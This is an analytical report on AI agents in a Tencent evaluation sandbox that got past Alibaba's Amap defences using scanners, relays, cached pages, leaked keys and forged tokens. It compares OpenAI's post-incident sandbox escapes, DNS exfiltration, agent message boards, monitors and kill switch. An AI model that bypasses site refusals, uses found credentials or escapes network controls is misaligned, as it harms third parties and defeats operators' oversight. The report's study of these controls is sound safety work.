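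DoNews then argues that if the models really came from other companies, Tencent must have been testing whether the sandbox could hold agents that were trying to get around a well-defended website. It notes that Tencent's Yao Shunyu has described the Hy4 preview as Hunyuan's first model with "RSI" across the whole development process. RSI usually stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and agents doing that work would need a strong sandbox. The theory has little to support it. A company has ordinary reasons to test rivals' models, and a sandbox test would hardly need entrance figures for more than 200 places. The word "unintended" would also be odd, because the agents would have been doing what the test was designed to provoke.

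DoNews concludes that the workarounds were the models' own habits and not something a reward had shaped. That is fair for Tencent's test, which was an evaluation and so did not reward the models as training can, but the original developers may well have rewarded such habits earlier. Tencent did not say whether it kept the transcripts or used any of them to train its own models.

### "Not from Tencent Hunyuan"

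The denial is ambiguous because "Hunyuan" can mean either the models or the unit, and the news reports interpreted it differently. Reuters wrote that the activity did not originate from Hunyuan's models, while Phoenix wrote that the models did not come from the Hunyuan team.

If Tencent meant the models, nobody outside the company can check the claim, since the researchers' comparison of coding styles was inconclusive. If Tencent meant that the Hunyuan team did not run the test, the claim is consistent with the earlier anonymous account, which described a separate evaluation team. But if Tencent meant that Hunyuan had no involvement, the sandbox's name casts serious doubt on the claim, and Tencent did not mention the sandbox.

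Hunyuan, the unit that was denying a connection, also announced the result of the review and promised the new controls. Tencent may have used Hunyuan's account because it best suited an English-speaking audience interested in AI. The "we" in the post could mean Hunyuan or Tencent as a whole, so it is unclear who carried out the review.

### "Unintended web-browsing behavior"

Swarmchasers calls an agent rogue if it acts outside its intended scope or finishes a task in an unintended way. Tencent avoided the word "rogue", but the agents, as it described them, nearly meet that definition.

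"Browsing" is accurate enough for reading a stored copy of a public page, but it understates what the agents did when they made requests with another company's leaked security code or tried to reach Alibaba's pre-production servers. Tencent neither confirmed nor disputed those findings.

Whether the behavior was unintended depends on the agent's instructions, which Tencent has not published. If they told the agent to use only public pages, using a leaked key would have broken a rule. If they asked only for an answer, using the key would have been something its operator failed to foresee. Tencent's wording covers both cases, but the second would be more Tencent's fault than the model's.

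An unnamed source had described the incident more mildly to 每日经济新闻 a day before the post, saying that the agents had behaved normally and were simply looking for every possible way to complete the task.

Both descriptions can be true, because behavior that is normal for AI agents may still be unwelcome to the company running them. But together they are awkward for Tencent, because if agents normally try every route they can find, a company that tests them should expect this and set limits beforehand. Tencent conceded more in public than the source did, since it would have little reason to tighten controls if nothing had gone wrong. Tencent did not necessarily change its mind, as the newspaper did not say whether its source worked there or spoke for the company.

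### "No deliberate targeting or coordination"

Answering the questions required figures from Amap's own navigation records, so whoever wrote them, or the program that generated them, sent agents after Amap's data for one place after another. In this sense, the test did deliberately target Amap.

Tencent can more reasonably deny that anyone told the agents to get around Amap's limits. Nothing the researchers found contradicts that. But the word "deliberate" leaves open the possibility that Tencent was careless. Anyone who had tried a few of these questions with the agents' own tools would have seen that Amap refused them. Tencent may never have tried, or it may have seen the refusals and let the test continue.

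Some evidence supports Tencent's claim. According to DoNews, the agents worked from the same sandbox on various tasks on at least six days, and one task concerned a cancer-statistics website. A test that drew on many websites would look much less like a campaign against Alibaba. The researchers found the fleet through its Amap traffic, so they could easily have missed most of its other work. Only Tencent knows what share of the questions depended on Amap, and it could support its claim by publishing that share without naming any of the models.

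Tencent agrees with Eicher and colleagues on coordination. The researchers had only public traces, while Tencent should be able to check the full transcripts and any files the runs shared. Tencent's finding could therefore be much stronger than theirs if it explained what it had examined.

DoNews printed Tencent's denial but wrote later in the same article that Tencent's agents communicate with each other. It offered no evidence for this, and the researchers' report suggests otherwise. The agents did write to the researchers' own service, and DoNews may have confused that with messages between agents.

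### The two measures

Tencent announced that it was strengthening its network access controls, which limit the outside addresses an agent can reach, and its monitoring of what agents do. It gave no details of either measure.

The verb is in the present tense in every version of the statement, including the one quoted in the Phoenix article. Phoenix nevertheless reported in its headline that Tencent had already strengthened its controls and monitoring. Judging by the post, the work was under way on 16 October but unfinished.

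"Strengthening" also implies that Tencent already had some controls and monitoring. The agents' traffic went through a proxy, which can be used for both. Tencent did not say whether the old rules allowed the security scanner and the page-reading services, or whether anyone was reading the proxy's records while the agents were running. The answers would show whether Tencent needed new tools or only had to use the ones it had.

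Both measures apply to agents that are already running. Tencent announced no change to how it writes test questions or instructions, although a question that depends on a single protected website could cause the same problem again.

Tencent said it takes "these findings" seriously, but that is hard to test except by what it does next. It is unclear whether the phrase refers to the findings of Swarmchasers or those of Tencent's own review. In the Chinese text, Tencent neither disputes nor confirms any of the researchers' figures.

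### What Tencent left out

The post does not specify which systems the measures cover. They might apply only to the sandbox used for this test, to all of Tencent's internal evaluations, or also to products such as WorkBuddy and QClaw. The largest gap is the agents that customers run on Tencent Cloud. If the new controls cover only Tencent's internal tests, a customer's agent could still use the same scanner against the same website.

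The mistaken reports that Tencent Cloud made the statement matter most here, because readers who believe them would naturally assume that it was tightening the rules for its customers. Tencent made no such promise. The post came from Hunyuan and was about evaluations, so the measures probably concern Tencent's own tests.

Tencent also gave no timetable and did not name the models. Without the names, the developers' other customers can't tell whether the agents they use might behave the same way. Tencent may have had contractual reasons for withholding the names, or may not have wanted to reveal which rivals it was studying.

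The post does not mention that the project had ended or that the review had found no sign of a break-in, both of which were in the earlier anonymous account. The second omission is more notable, because that finding would have reassured Alibaba the most. Tencent may have left it out to keep the post short, or because it was reluctant to make so firm a statement while the requests to the pre-production servers remained unexplained. Tencent also does not apologize in the post, or say whether it had contacted Alibaba or deleted the data that the agents obtained.

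Tencent reported only the conclusion of its review. It did not say who carried it out, which records they read or how many runs they covered. American companies have published more about their own incidents. DoNews recounts that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved before. OpenAI's security monitoring detected odd activity on 19 July, and the company connected it with the hack a day later. Anthropic disclosed that 15 systems had installed a malicious software package from one of its models. Those incidents did more harm and called for a fuller account, and two days is not long to prepare one. But even a single detail, such as the date when Tencent first noticed the Amap requests, would have shown whether its monitoring had worked at all.

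Tencent did not mention any outside check on the review or the new controls. An outside organisation, the AI evaluator METR, did investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Eicher and colleagues cite its investigation.

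## How Alibaba, the researchers and other observers responded

### Alibaba

Alibaba declined to comment when Reuters asked about the incident, according to The Straits Times. The detailed accounts in 每日经济新闻 on 15 October and 钛媒体 on 17 October quote nobody from Alibaba or Amap, and mention no complaint, lawsuit or change to Amap's defences. English-language news seems to carry no later statement from the company, though Alibaba may have issued one in Chinese.

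The researchers and a person close to Tencent both reported no sign of a break-in. Alibaba is best placed to confirm this but has not done so publicly, as far as the coverage shows. Its server records should show whether its pre-production machines answered the agents, and how much traffic reached Amap by routes other than the public scanner. The researchers had no access to those records.

### The researchers: small, general and likely to recur

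每日经济新闻 reports that Ethan Elasky, one of the project's leads, believes the agents do not seem to have broken into other systems and that the incident was far smaller than the summer's Hugging Face hack. The public evidence supports both points, since the researchers never saw more than 14 runs at once on Amap.

Jonathan Elsworth Eicher, another lead, was more worried about the pattern than about the event. Eicher told reporters that the case was a useful warning because it showed that such behavior was real and not just OpenAI marketing itself. Some suspect that AI companies advertise their models' power when they disclose alarming behavior. The Amap case is good evidence against that suspicion, because Tencent disclosed nothing until outsiders had published the evidence, and failing to read a zoo's web page does not make a model look powerful.

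Eicher called the behavior a general trait of these agents and said it would happen again. Eicher and colleagues write that they do not believe the problem is unique to Tencent. They think the case shows that alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, is still unsolved.

The record from other companies supports them. 每日经济新闻 lists an Anthropic model that reportedly tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, and a Gemini model from Google that entered three companies' systems without permission during a security test. Two less dramatic cases in 字母AI's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了* (2026), a commentary published on 钛媒体's website, are closer to what happened on Amap:

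- From mid-April to late June, OpenAI's agents tried to get data from the statistics website of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. When the site refused, they had other people's tools send their requests and disguised keywords to get past its checks.
- On 9 October, Anthropic described models that read a configuration file a website sends to browsers, took an access token from it and used the token to get data that should have been paid for.

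The UNCTAD agents used nearly the same methods as the agents on Amap, and Anthropic's models did something close to using a leaked key. At least two American companies have therefore had agents that reacted to a refusal in this way, so the cause is unlikely to be a fault specific to Tencent's setup.

It is much less clear how common the behavior is. Researchers and companies notice the runs that go wrong. Nobody has published how many agents reported a refusal from Amap and stopped, and the public scanner's log would not include them. Calling the behavior "general" is fair if that means agents from several developers do it, but the evidence can't show that most do.

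Eicher and colleagues predict that operators will find their models increasingly hard to restrain if capabilities keep advancing as they have. A single incident can't establish a trend, but the agents on Amap tried many methods and mostly failed, so more capable agents with the same habits would presumably get through more often. Whether they would keep those habits depends on what developers reward in training, which the Amap case doesn't show.

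### How the press described it

Elasky's post about the report had 850,000 views by 15 October, according to 每日经济新闻, and the story spread quickly through technology media. *AI Agents Linked to Tencent Cloud Probed Alibaba's Amap, Researchers Say* (Abdullahi, 2026), published on the trade site eSecurity Planet, framed the story as a matter of agent security controls. Its title used the cautious terms "linked to" and "probed" a day before Tencent first commented publicly.

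Later English headlines were less accurate. In a headline on 20 October, Amir wrote that Tencent had admitted its agents made more than 2,600 attempts to slip past Alibaba's defences. Tencent had admitted to the evaluations and to unintended browsing, but its post as published gives no number of attempts. Two days later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud reach* that the agents tried to "crack" Amap. That word fits some of what they did. 钛媒体 describes programs that intercepted the security tokens Amap's page generates, ran Alibaba's own script to make new ones, or tried to replace the function that produces them. Amap rejected the tokens the programs made. "Crack" is a poor description of reading a cached page, which is how the agents got the answers they are known to have obtained.

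Reuters called the case apparently the first of its kind that a major Chinese company had acknowledged. It did not say this was the first case of misbehavior in Chinese AI, and there had been an earlier one. In August, a headline in 每日经济新闻 had described Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as breaking out and sneaking off to the code-sharing site GitHub to copy answers. Reuters also ranked the Amap case below the American ones, among which it counted a fake homicide tip lodged by an Anthropic agent.

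*Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke in The Straits Times, called the incident the "latest warning shot" and observed that agents can cause chaos without evil intentions. That is a sound reading, but the "Chinese AI" in the headline is not established. The agents ran on a Chinese company's cloud and sought a Chinese company's data, but the models are unidentified. Tencent says the models came from other developers, and some could be American. Eicher and colleagues were more exact, writing only that the case ran on Chinese infrastructure and involved Chinese companies.

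### "Jailbreak", "out of control" and "rogue"

观察者网 and IT之家 both used the word 越狱 in their headlines. It literally means escaping from prison, and Chinese writers also use it for jailbreaking.

Neither meaning of "jailbreak" fits. In English, to jailbreak a model usually means to write a prompt that gets it to ignore its safety training, and there is no sign that anyone did this to the agents before they probed Amap. An escape from prison would mean that the agents got out of Tencent's sandbox, and the researchers found no evidence of that. The agents tried to get past the barrier around Amap's data. The 观察者网 headline puts "jailbreak" next to a count of more than 2,600 probes, which could easily leave readers thinking that the agents escaped that many times.

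According to 钛媒体, many reports used another word, 失控, or "out of control". This is harder to judge because it can mean either that the operator could no longer stop the agents or only that nobody was restraining them. Nothing public suggests that the operator was unable to stop them. The researchers describe no agent that resisted a shutdown, and an operator whose proxy carries all the agents' traffic can cut it off. It is plausible that nobody was restraining the agents, since they worked on Amap for eleven days and continued after the preliminary report was public.

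钛媒体 compared the episode to an exam without an invigilator rather than calling it a deliberate commercial attack. The comparison explains well how a dull question could lead to so much activity, but it makes the incident sound more contained than it was. A student who cheats mostly harms the exam, whereas these agents used a free security scanner as their browser, sent tens of thousands of requests to Amap and used another company's credentials.

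"Rogue" is the most defensible of the three words, as long as it keeps the researchers' meaning. But their definition is very broad, because it counts any unintended way of finishing a task. It covers both the Hugging Face hack and an agent that reads a stored copy of a page its operator expected it to open directly. Many readers will also take "rogue" to mean that the agents had turned against their operator. According to 钛媒体, the researchers explicitly rejected that reading and said the term does not imply that an AI has plans of its own. The record supports them, because everything the agents are known to have done on Amap was aimed at answering the question they had apparently been given.

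An unnamed source at the other end of the range told 每日经济新闻 that the agents were only being persistent. Persistence explains the number of attempts but doesn't excuse the leaked security code.

### Were these agents gentler than American ones?

字母AI made the most sympathetic case for the agents. It said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attack obstacles directly, by exploiting flaws in servers or uploading malicious packages, while Tencent's agents looked for ways around them. They tried different browsers, relays and cached copies, and when all that failed they asked someone for help. 字母AI called this the sort of probing an engineer would do, and pointed out that there was no evidence that the agents had entered private systems.

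The tasks probably explain much of the contrast. The worst American cases that 字母AI describes took place during cybersecurity evaluations, where the model's job is to find and exploit weaknesses. The agents on Amap had to look up which gate people use. A model that breaks into a server in a hacking test might behave more mildly when answering a question about a zoo, and OpenAI's agents, which were looking for statistics on the UNCTAD site, did mostly go around its barriers rather than break through them. Nobody outside Tencent knows which models were used on Amap, so the comparison may not even be between different companies' models.

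字母AI also emphasized the agents' politeness. The researchers wrote that they found the agents' thank-yous touching, and that writing them might have taken time away from the agents' task. The agents also talked more freely when the researchers wrote in Chinese and offered help. The story was charming and made several headlines, but polite messages don't show how an agent will treat a website, and other runs in the same fleet had used a leaked key.

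### The commercial reading

Chinese technology media were more interested than English-language outlets in why the agents had gone to Amap. 钛媒体 gave the fullest answer, distinguishing the value of the data from the value of being able to get it.

On this reading, the entrance figures had almost no value to Tencent as data but made a nearly ideal test question, because a model can't recall them from training and has to get them from Amap.

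The same numbers help protect Amap's business. Its ranking of local businesses relies on the same kind of navigation records, and the company says nobody can pay for a place in it. Amap has also begun to package such information for AI. Shortly before the incident became news, it launched an open platform called 千舆 at Alibaba's cloud conference. Agents can call the platform's tools to get data on more than 80 million places and on how busy different areas are.

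钛媒体 then suggested that the evaluation may really have measured whether an agent can get everyday local information from a real platform despite the platform's defenses. Tencent and Alibaba both want that ability. Tencent began limited testing of 小微 (Xiaowei), an AI assistant inside WeChat, in June, and Alibaba's Qwen app gained a life-assistant feature in January that connects to Alibaba's own services. An assistant that can reach more services is more useful, so people will start there instead of opening a map app. 钛媒体 added that this reasoning describes the industry and doesn't prove that Tencent meant to take Alibaba's data.

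This account is persuasive about why someone would write such questions, but less so about what Tencent stood to gain. If the models belonged to other developers, a good score would not have directly improved Tencent's own assistant, though it could have shown Tencent which model to license or given Hunyuan a score to beat. The results were also a poor argument for getting data this way, because a product that needs about a dozen attempts per place and usually fails is no use to a family standing outside a zoo.

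### Tencent Maps opens its own data to agents

The practical alternative is for a map company to deliberately give agents access, as Tencent did with its own maps two weeks after its statement. 字母榜 (2026) reported in *腾讯地图想把所有Agent都拉进朋友圈* that Tencent Maps presented a full set of services for agents at the company's annual conference on 31 October.

The set has three parts. AI services let users ask about places and routes in ordinary language. A server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, gives agents a fixed way to request map functions. Ready-made "skills" bundle those functions for particular jobs. For instance, someone who asks Xiaowei where Shenzhen's Sea World is gets a Tencent Maps card and can open a mini-program from it for more information. An agent with such an interface does not need to disguise itself as a browser.

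At a press meeting on 28 October, Zhong Xiangping, the Tencent vice-president in charge of the business, said that Tencent Maps would not turn away any partner. Its partners already include the phone maker OPPO and the smart-glasses maker Rokid. 字母榜 names ByteDance's chatbot Doubao among the outside products it is trying to partner with, but not Alibaba's Qwen. Tencent reasons that people increasingly look up places in chatbots but will still use a specialised map service for more complex tasks. It also has evidence that a map improves an answer. In its work with OPPO, more than 30% of users clicked on answers about weather or outings that came with a picture, compared with between 10% and 20% for answers without one.

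The article does not mention the Amap incident, and a launch of this size was probably in preparation long before October, so it would be wrong to treat the launch as Tencent's response. It is better evidence for 钛媒体's broader point, because two rivals began offering agents supervised access to their maps within a few weeks of each other.

Such official access would not necessarily have helped the agents on Amap. Tencent Maps can't supply the share of Amap users who choose a zoo's north gate, and 钛媒体 does not say whether 千舆 offers figures on gate use or whether Alibaba would sell them to Tencent. Each owner decides what data to provide through official access, and if an evaluation requires data the owner has left out, the agents have to go back to the web page.

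### Regulators, lawyers and safety specialists

The accounts by Reuters, 每日经济新闻 and 钛媒体 quote no regulators or lawyers and don't apply any particular law to what the agents did. 钛媒体 came closest to the legal question when it wrote that agents are entering the real internet in large numbers while platform rules, the division of responsibility and the ability to monitor have not advanced since the age of crawlers. Dividing responsibility is the hard part in the Amap case because the developer trained the model, Tencent by its own account ran the evaluation, and another company left its key where anyone could copy it.

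In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column published before the full report, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a Chinese government safety framework raises the possibility that AI progress could speed itself up. Thorbecke wanted the United States and China to create direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. The Amap case modestly supports this idea, since the researchers published while the agents were still running and Tencent learned of the findings at an unknown later date.

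ByteDance announced a new unit for model and agent safety in the same week as Tencent's statement. Reuters mentioned the two together but did not claim that one caused the other. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the recent run of agent intrusions an early warning for the whole industry when he spoke in Dublin on the day the full report came out. 每日经济新闻 does not report that he mentioned Amap.

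According to 字母AI, Simon Willison gave more specific advice, saying that every lab running agents on the internet should review what its sandboxes can reach and design evaluations that the open web can't so easily contaminate. The Amap questions are now contaminated in this way, because the answer for Chengdu Zoo is in the news and an agent can find it without visiting Amap. 字母AI worried about a slower version of the same effect, in which the traces these agents left online could enter the training data of future models and influence how they behave.

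According to its summary, Thorbecke's later column, *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* (2026), called for AI companies to invest more in discovering, tracking and, above all, disclosing what their agents do. Tencent promised better monitoring, which could help with discovery and tracking, but it did not promise to disclose the results.

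## What network access control and agent monitoring can involve

Tencent published no design with its October statement, so the details of what it built are not public. But engineers use the terms "network access control" and "agent monitoring" in fairly settled ways, and OpenAI has described its own versions of both at length since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI is therefore the best documented comparison, although its incident was much more serious.

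### The Hugging Face break-in

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the break-in to a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. From 8 July, agents used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public web. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on its production servers and copy four private code repositories.

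In one of their methods, an agent had a public screenshot service open a web address that contained a program, much as the agents on Amap did with the security scanner.

The trigger was similar too, because the agents mostly broke the rules when the intended route didn't work. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. In May, during training, OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. The agent couldn't open them without internet access, so it tried to break into the package service. An agent asked about a zoo gate is in much the same position if the only source blocks automated visitors.

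OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, collects the company's new measures. Three are relevant to Tencent's promise: OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access, continually tests whether they could escape, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### How network access control works

In a typical arrangement, an agent's request for a web page goes through these steps:

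1. The request leaves the sandbox by the only route that the network settings allow, which leads to the proxy.
2. The proxy notes which run sent the request and where it is going. If the proxy decrypts traffic, it can also read the full web address, the contents and any credentials.
3. The proxy compares the request with the operator's rules.
4. It forwards the request, refuses it, or forwards it and marks it for review.
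5. The website's reply, or the refusal, goes back to the agent as text, and the loop continues.

Tencent already offers website owners a tool with similar choices. According to *Tencent Cloud EdgeOne Launches Free AI Crawler Control*, which the Australian news agency AAP carried in February 2026, a site can monitor, block or allow an AI crawler, or challenge it with a verification step. The tool recognises crawlers by their user-agent strings, so an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser could get past it. An operator's proxy can identify an agent's requests more easily, since every request from the sandbox comes from a known run.

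The arrangement works only if the proxy is the only way out. At OpenAI, the package service also provided a way out. OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but on 20 September an agent working on a search exercise got out through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The agent used a faulty setting to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the November document.

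OpenAI now uses three overlapping barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that these agents found holes in the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the findings into escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks.

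The result suggests that companies should attack a new barrier before trusting it, so that a test finds such holes before a model in training uses them. In the Amap incident, by contrast, the agents apparently never got round Tencent's proxy, so the problem was probably what the proxy's rules allowed.

#### Permitted sites and forbidden sites

An operator can write those rules as a list of forbidden sites or a list of permitted ones. A list of forbidden sites allows everything else, so a browsing agent can still use most of the web, but the operator has to think of every unwanted route in advance. The agents on Amap tried so many relays, scanners and stored copies that anyone writing such a list would usually have been blocking routes only after the agents had tried them.

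A list of permitted sites blocks everything else, including routes nobody thought of. OpenAI is moving its research clusters to this approach, limiting their outside connections to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations.

A short list of permitted sites can still let an agent reach sites that aren't on it, because some sites fetch other sites on request. A translation service, for example, will open almost any page, so permitting one comes close to permitting the whole web. OpenAI draws the same lesson from its package service, where cutting direct internet access was not enough while agents could reach another system that had it.

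#### Limits on request rates and credentials

A proxy can also cap how often agents contact a site. For a fleet, the operator has to count across all runs, because repeated attempts at one place might look like ordinary persistence in a single run but add up across the fleet. On 4 October, a cap of three scans for each of the 213 places would have cut the day's total from 1,810 to 639.

Credentials need separate rules, starting with the ones the operator issues. OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same login for the package service, and agents used it to leave messages for each other. The company has since stopped giving it to new research jobs.

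Credentials that agents find for themselves are harder to control. In May, an OpenAI agent looking for a missing file used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token, even though its web access was supervised. A proxy that decrypts traffic could refuse any request containing a key that the operator didn't issue. But many ordinary web pages send their own keys, including Amap's, so a strict rule would break normal browsing. The leaked Amap keys were also inside programs that the agents had packed into addresses for the scanner, so a proxy would have had to unpack those programs to find the keys.

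### How agent monitoring works

#### Records and alerts

Monitoring starts with network records, which show where requests went, when, and how much data they carried, and transcripts, which show the commands an agent issued and what came back. A transcript may also include the model's chain of thought, the text it produces as it works through a problem. Network records are easy to keep and good for spotting unusual activity, but the transcript is usually needed to explain it. For example, a network record could show that an agent used a leaked key, while the transcript might show whether the agent had read that the key belonged to someone else.

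Fixed rules trigger the simplest alerts, for example when an agent exceeds a daily limit on requests to one site or tries to reach a forbidden address. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch.

Fixed rules miss behavior that nobody has described in advance, so OpenAI also uses models to monitor other models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the commands, the available reasoning and the order of events. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four such automated layers before a person steps in.

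Tencent could copy only part of this for third-party models. To read a model's internal activity, a company has to run the model on its own machines, which it can do if the developer lets others download the weights. If Tencent used a model through the developer's online service, it could still review the commands and replies but might not see the full reasoning.

#### Who reviews an alert

Someone then has to decide whether to act. When OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

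OpenAI had learned from experience that it needed such a rule. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were scanning the research network. Responders found that agents in the cybersecurity test were using the package service to leave messages for each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents reached the internet eleven days later.

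OpenAI believes that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight a system it expanded because of the incident. A page would also have achieved little if the responders had made the same decision as in June.

#### How a run is stopped

Stopping an agent can take much longer than detecting its behavior. In the DNS case of 20 September, monitoring detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The job still ran for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI had announced the 30-minute rule a month earlier, so either the rule didn't cover this alert or the responders missed the deadline by a wide margin. The company paused training and evaluation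 of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

OpenAI has since built a central off switch called Control Room. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. An agent needs new output from the model for every step, and each time the job requests some, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request and the agent stops.

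This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each of their programs. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software blocks all the requests it covers until Control Room is working again.

OpenAI's *Control Room* says the 35-second limit runs from "a decision to intervene". In September, most of the two and a half hours passed after a person had started looking at the case, so a faster switch would have helped only if the delay came from slow machinery rather than hesitation. Such a switch also cannot recall what an agent has already sent out, so a program running in a public scanner's browser would keep running until it finished.

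### The same measures applied to the Chengdu Zoo question

For an agent trying to find out which gate of Chengdu Zoo most people navigate to, the measures would have had very different effects.

| Measure | Would it have limited the activity? |
|---|---|
| Forbidding Amap's own addresses | Barely, because scanners and relays fetch Amap's pages for the agent |
| Forbidding the scanner and known relays | Yes, until an agent found another service |
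| Permitting only listed sites | Yes, unless a listed site fetches other pages |
| Capping requests across all runs | Yes in number, but an agent could still use a leaked key |
| Refusing keys the operator didn't issue | Only if the proxy could find them inside packed programs |
| Counting daily visits to each site | No, but it would have revealed the activity within days |
| Reviewing transcripts automatically | No, but it could have revealed the leaked keys soon after their use |
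| A central off switch | Yes, once somebody decided to use it |

Blocking Amap is the most obvious rule but one of the weakest. If Tencent had done so after the first complaint, the scanner would still have opened Amap's pages from its own machines, and the proxy would have recorded visits to a security service. A proxy that decrypts traffic could have found Amap's name in those requests, but only if it had been configured to search for it.

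The outside researchers found the fleet by counting visits, which is a crude method. Tencent presumably had better information in its own proxy's records from the first day. The researchers' log held 164 Amap reports by the end of 30 September, compared with 2,818 recorded attempts by 8 October. If a reviewer had noticed the pattern on the evening of 30 September and stopped the test, more than 90% of the recorded activity would not have happened.

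Monitoring would have saved nothing without that second step. Even the researchers' public report did not end the test at once.

Clearer instructions might have helped as much as either measure. In early experiments, OpenAI gave agents in its cybersecurity test the harness and system prompt from its coding product Codex, which tell a model to stay within bounds. This could reduce the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its level under the sparser prompts OpenAI uses for research.

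That is a striking effect for a few paragraphs of text, although it comes from preliminary work on OpenAI's own models. If the agents on Amap already had an instruction to use only public data, it was too vague. A useful instruction would have needed to mention leaked keys, specify what to do when a site refuses a request, and let the agent report that it couldn't find the answer. The grader would also have needed to accept that report.

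Codex also has a check that falls between control and monitoring, in which a second model reviews commands that need extra permissions before they run and either asks the user or blocks them. In OpenAI's early tests, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs. It would probably be less effective in the Amap incident, where an ordinary visit to a public scanner might not need extra permission.

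### What strict limits do to a browsing test

A browsing test is meant to measure how well a model finds information on a large, untidy web, and every limit makes that web smaller. A list of permitted sites has to include the one with the answer, so a short list nearly gives the answer away. A list long enough to hide the answer probably also includes sites that can fetch other pages, which could let the model get around the limits.

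OpenAI avoids the problem in training by using a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company does this because alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure all currently have limits. OpenAI restricts high-risk research jobs to the stored copy and decides case by case whether other jobs can fetch live pages.

Stored pages don't change or show visitors puzzles to solve, so they can test searching and reading but not how a model handles a live website. They would still have suited the Amap questions well, because the answers would have stayed fixed. Someone would first have had to save the pages for a little over 200 places. A person with a browser could probably have done this in an afternoon, but a program would have run into the same checks that stopped the agents.

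The stored copy would also have hidden the behavior that caused the trouble, because an offline test wouldn't show what an outside model does when a website refuses it access. Tencent could build a mock map site that blocks automated visitors, leave a decoy key in some sample code, and record which models use the key. This would test for the behavior without sending any requests to Alibaba.

Before OpenAI releases a model to the public, its staff use it for real work, and the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies less on isolation from then on. The company tests the model's behavior before this stage, monitors all use of its frontier models, and watches particularly for data going where it shouldn't.

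Staff use is probably a fairer comparison for Tencent than OpenAI's training rules. The models on Amap came from other developers, so most had presumably finished training, and the test needed the web. By the standard for staff use, Tencent could reasonably have allowed live browsing as long as someone monitored it.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the models it covers, though the figure varies widely between jobs. A developer running thousands of agents would notice the expense. The Amap test seems to have been small, so monitoring it would have added little cost.

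### How much Tencent has documented

OpenAI has published times, causes, costs and its own failures, so outsiders can, for example, compare the promise of a pause within 30 minutes with the two and a half hours that the September case took. Tencent's promise, which The Straits Times reported in a single clause, includes no details that outsiders could check this way.

OpenAI published all this in stages, however. It disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and released the technical report five weeks later, on 26 August. Its posts on containment and monitoring followed in late October, and the document that ties them together came four months after the first disclosure. At the same pace, a detailed report from Tencent would have been due around 20 November.

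It is unclear whether Tencent has published a fuller account, which would most likely appear in the documentation for its Hy4 model or in its company reports.

Tencent's cloud business was selling similar controls before the incident. In July, AAP carried a description of ADP 4.0, a Tencent Cloud platform businesses use to build and manage agents. Before a company's staff can share a custom skill there, the skill has to pass a code scan, reviews of the data it uses and its outside connections, and a check that its software components are on an approved list. Dashboards also show managers the number of calls, response quality, cost and errors in real time.

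These checks would have caught only part of what happened on Amap, because they examine a skill before anyone shares it, and the agents on Amap wrote new programs during a run. The dashboards might have helped more, because hundreds of failed page loads in a day would stand out in a count of errors. The platform came out three months before Tencent's statement, so it can't be one of the new measures, and there is no sign that the evaluation team used it. But it shows that Tencent already knew how to check an agent's outside connections for paying customers.
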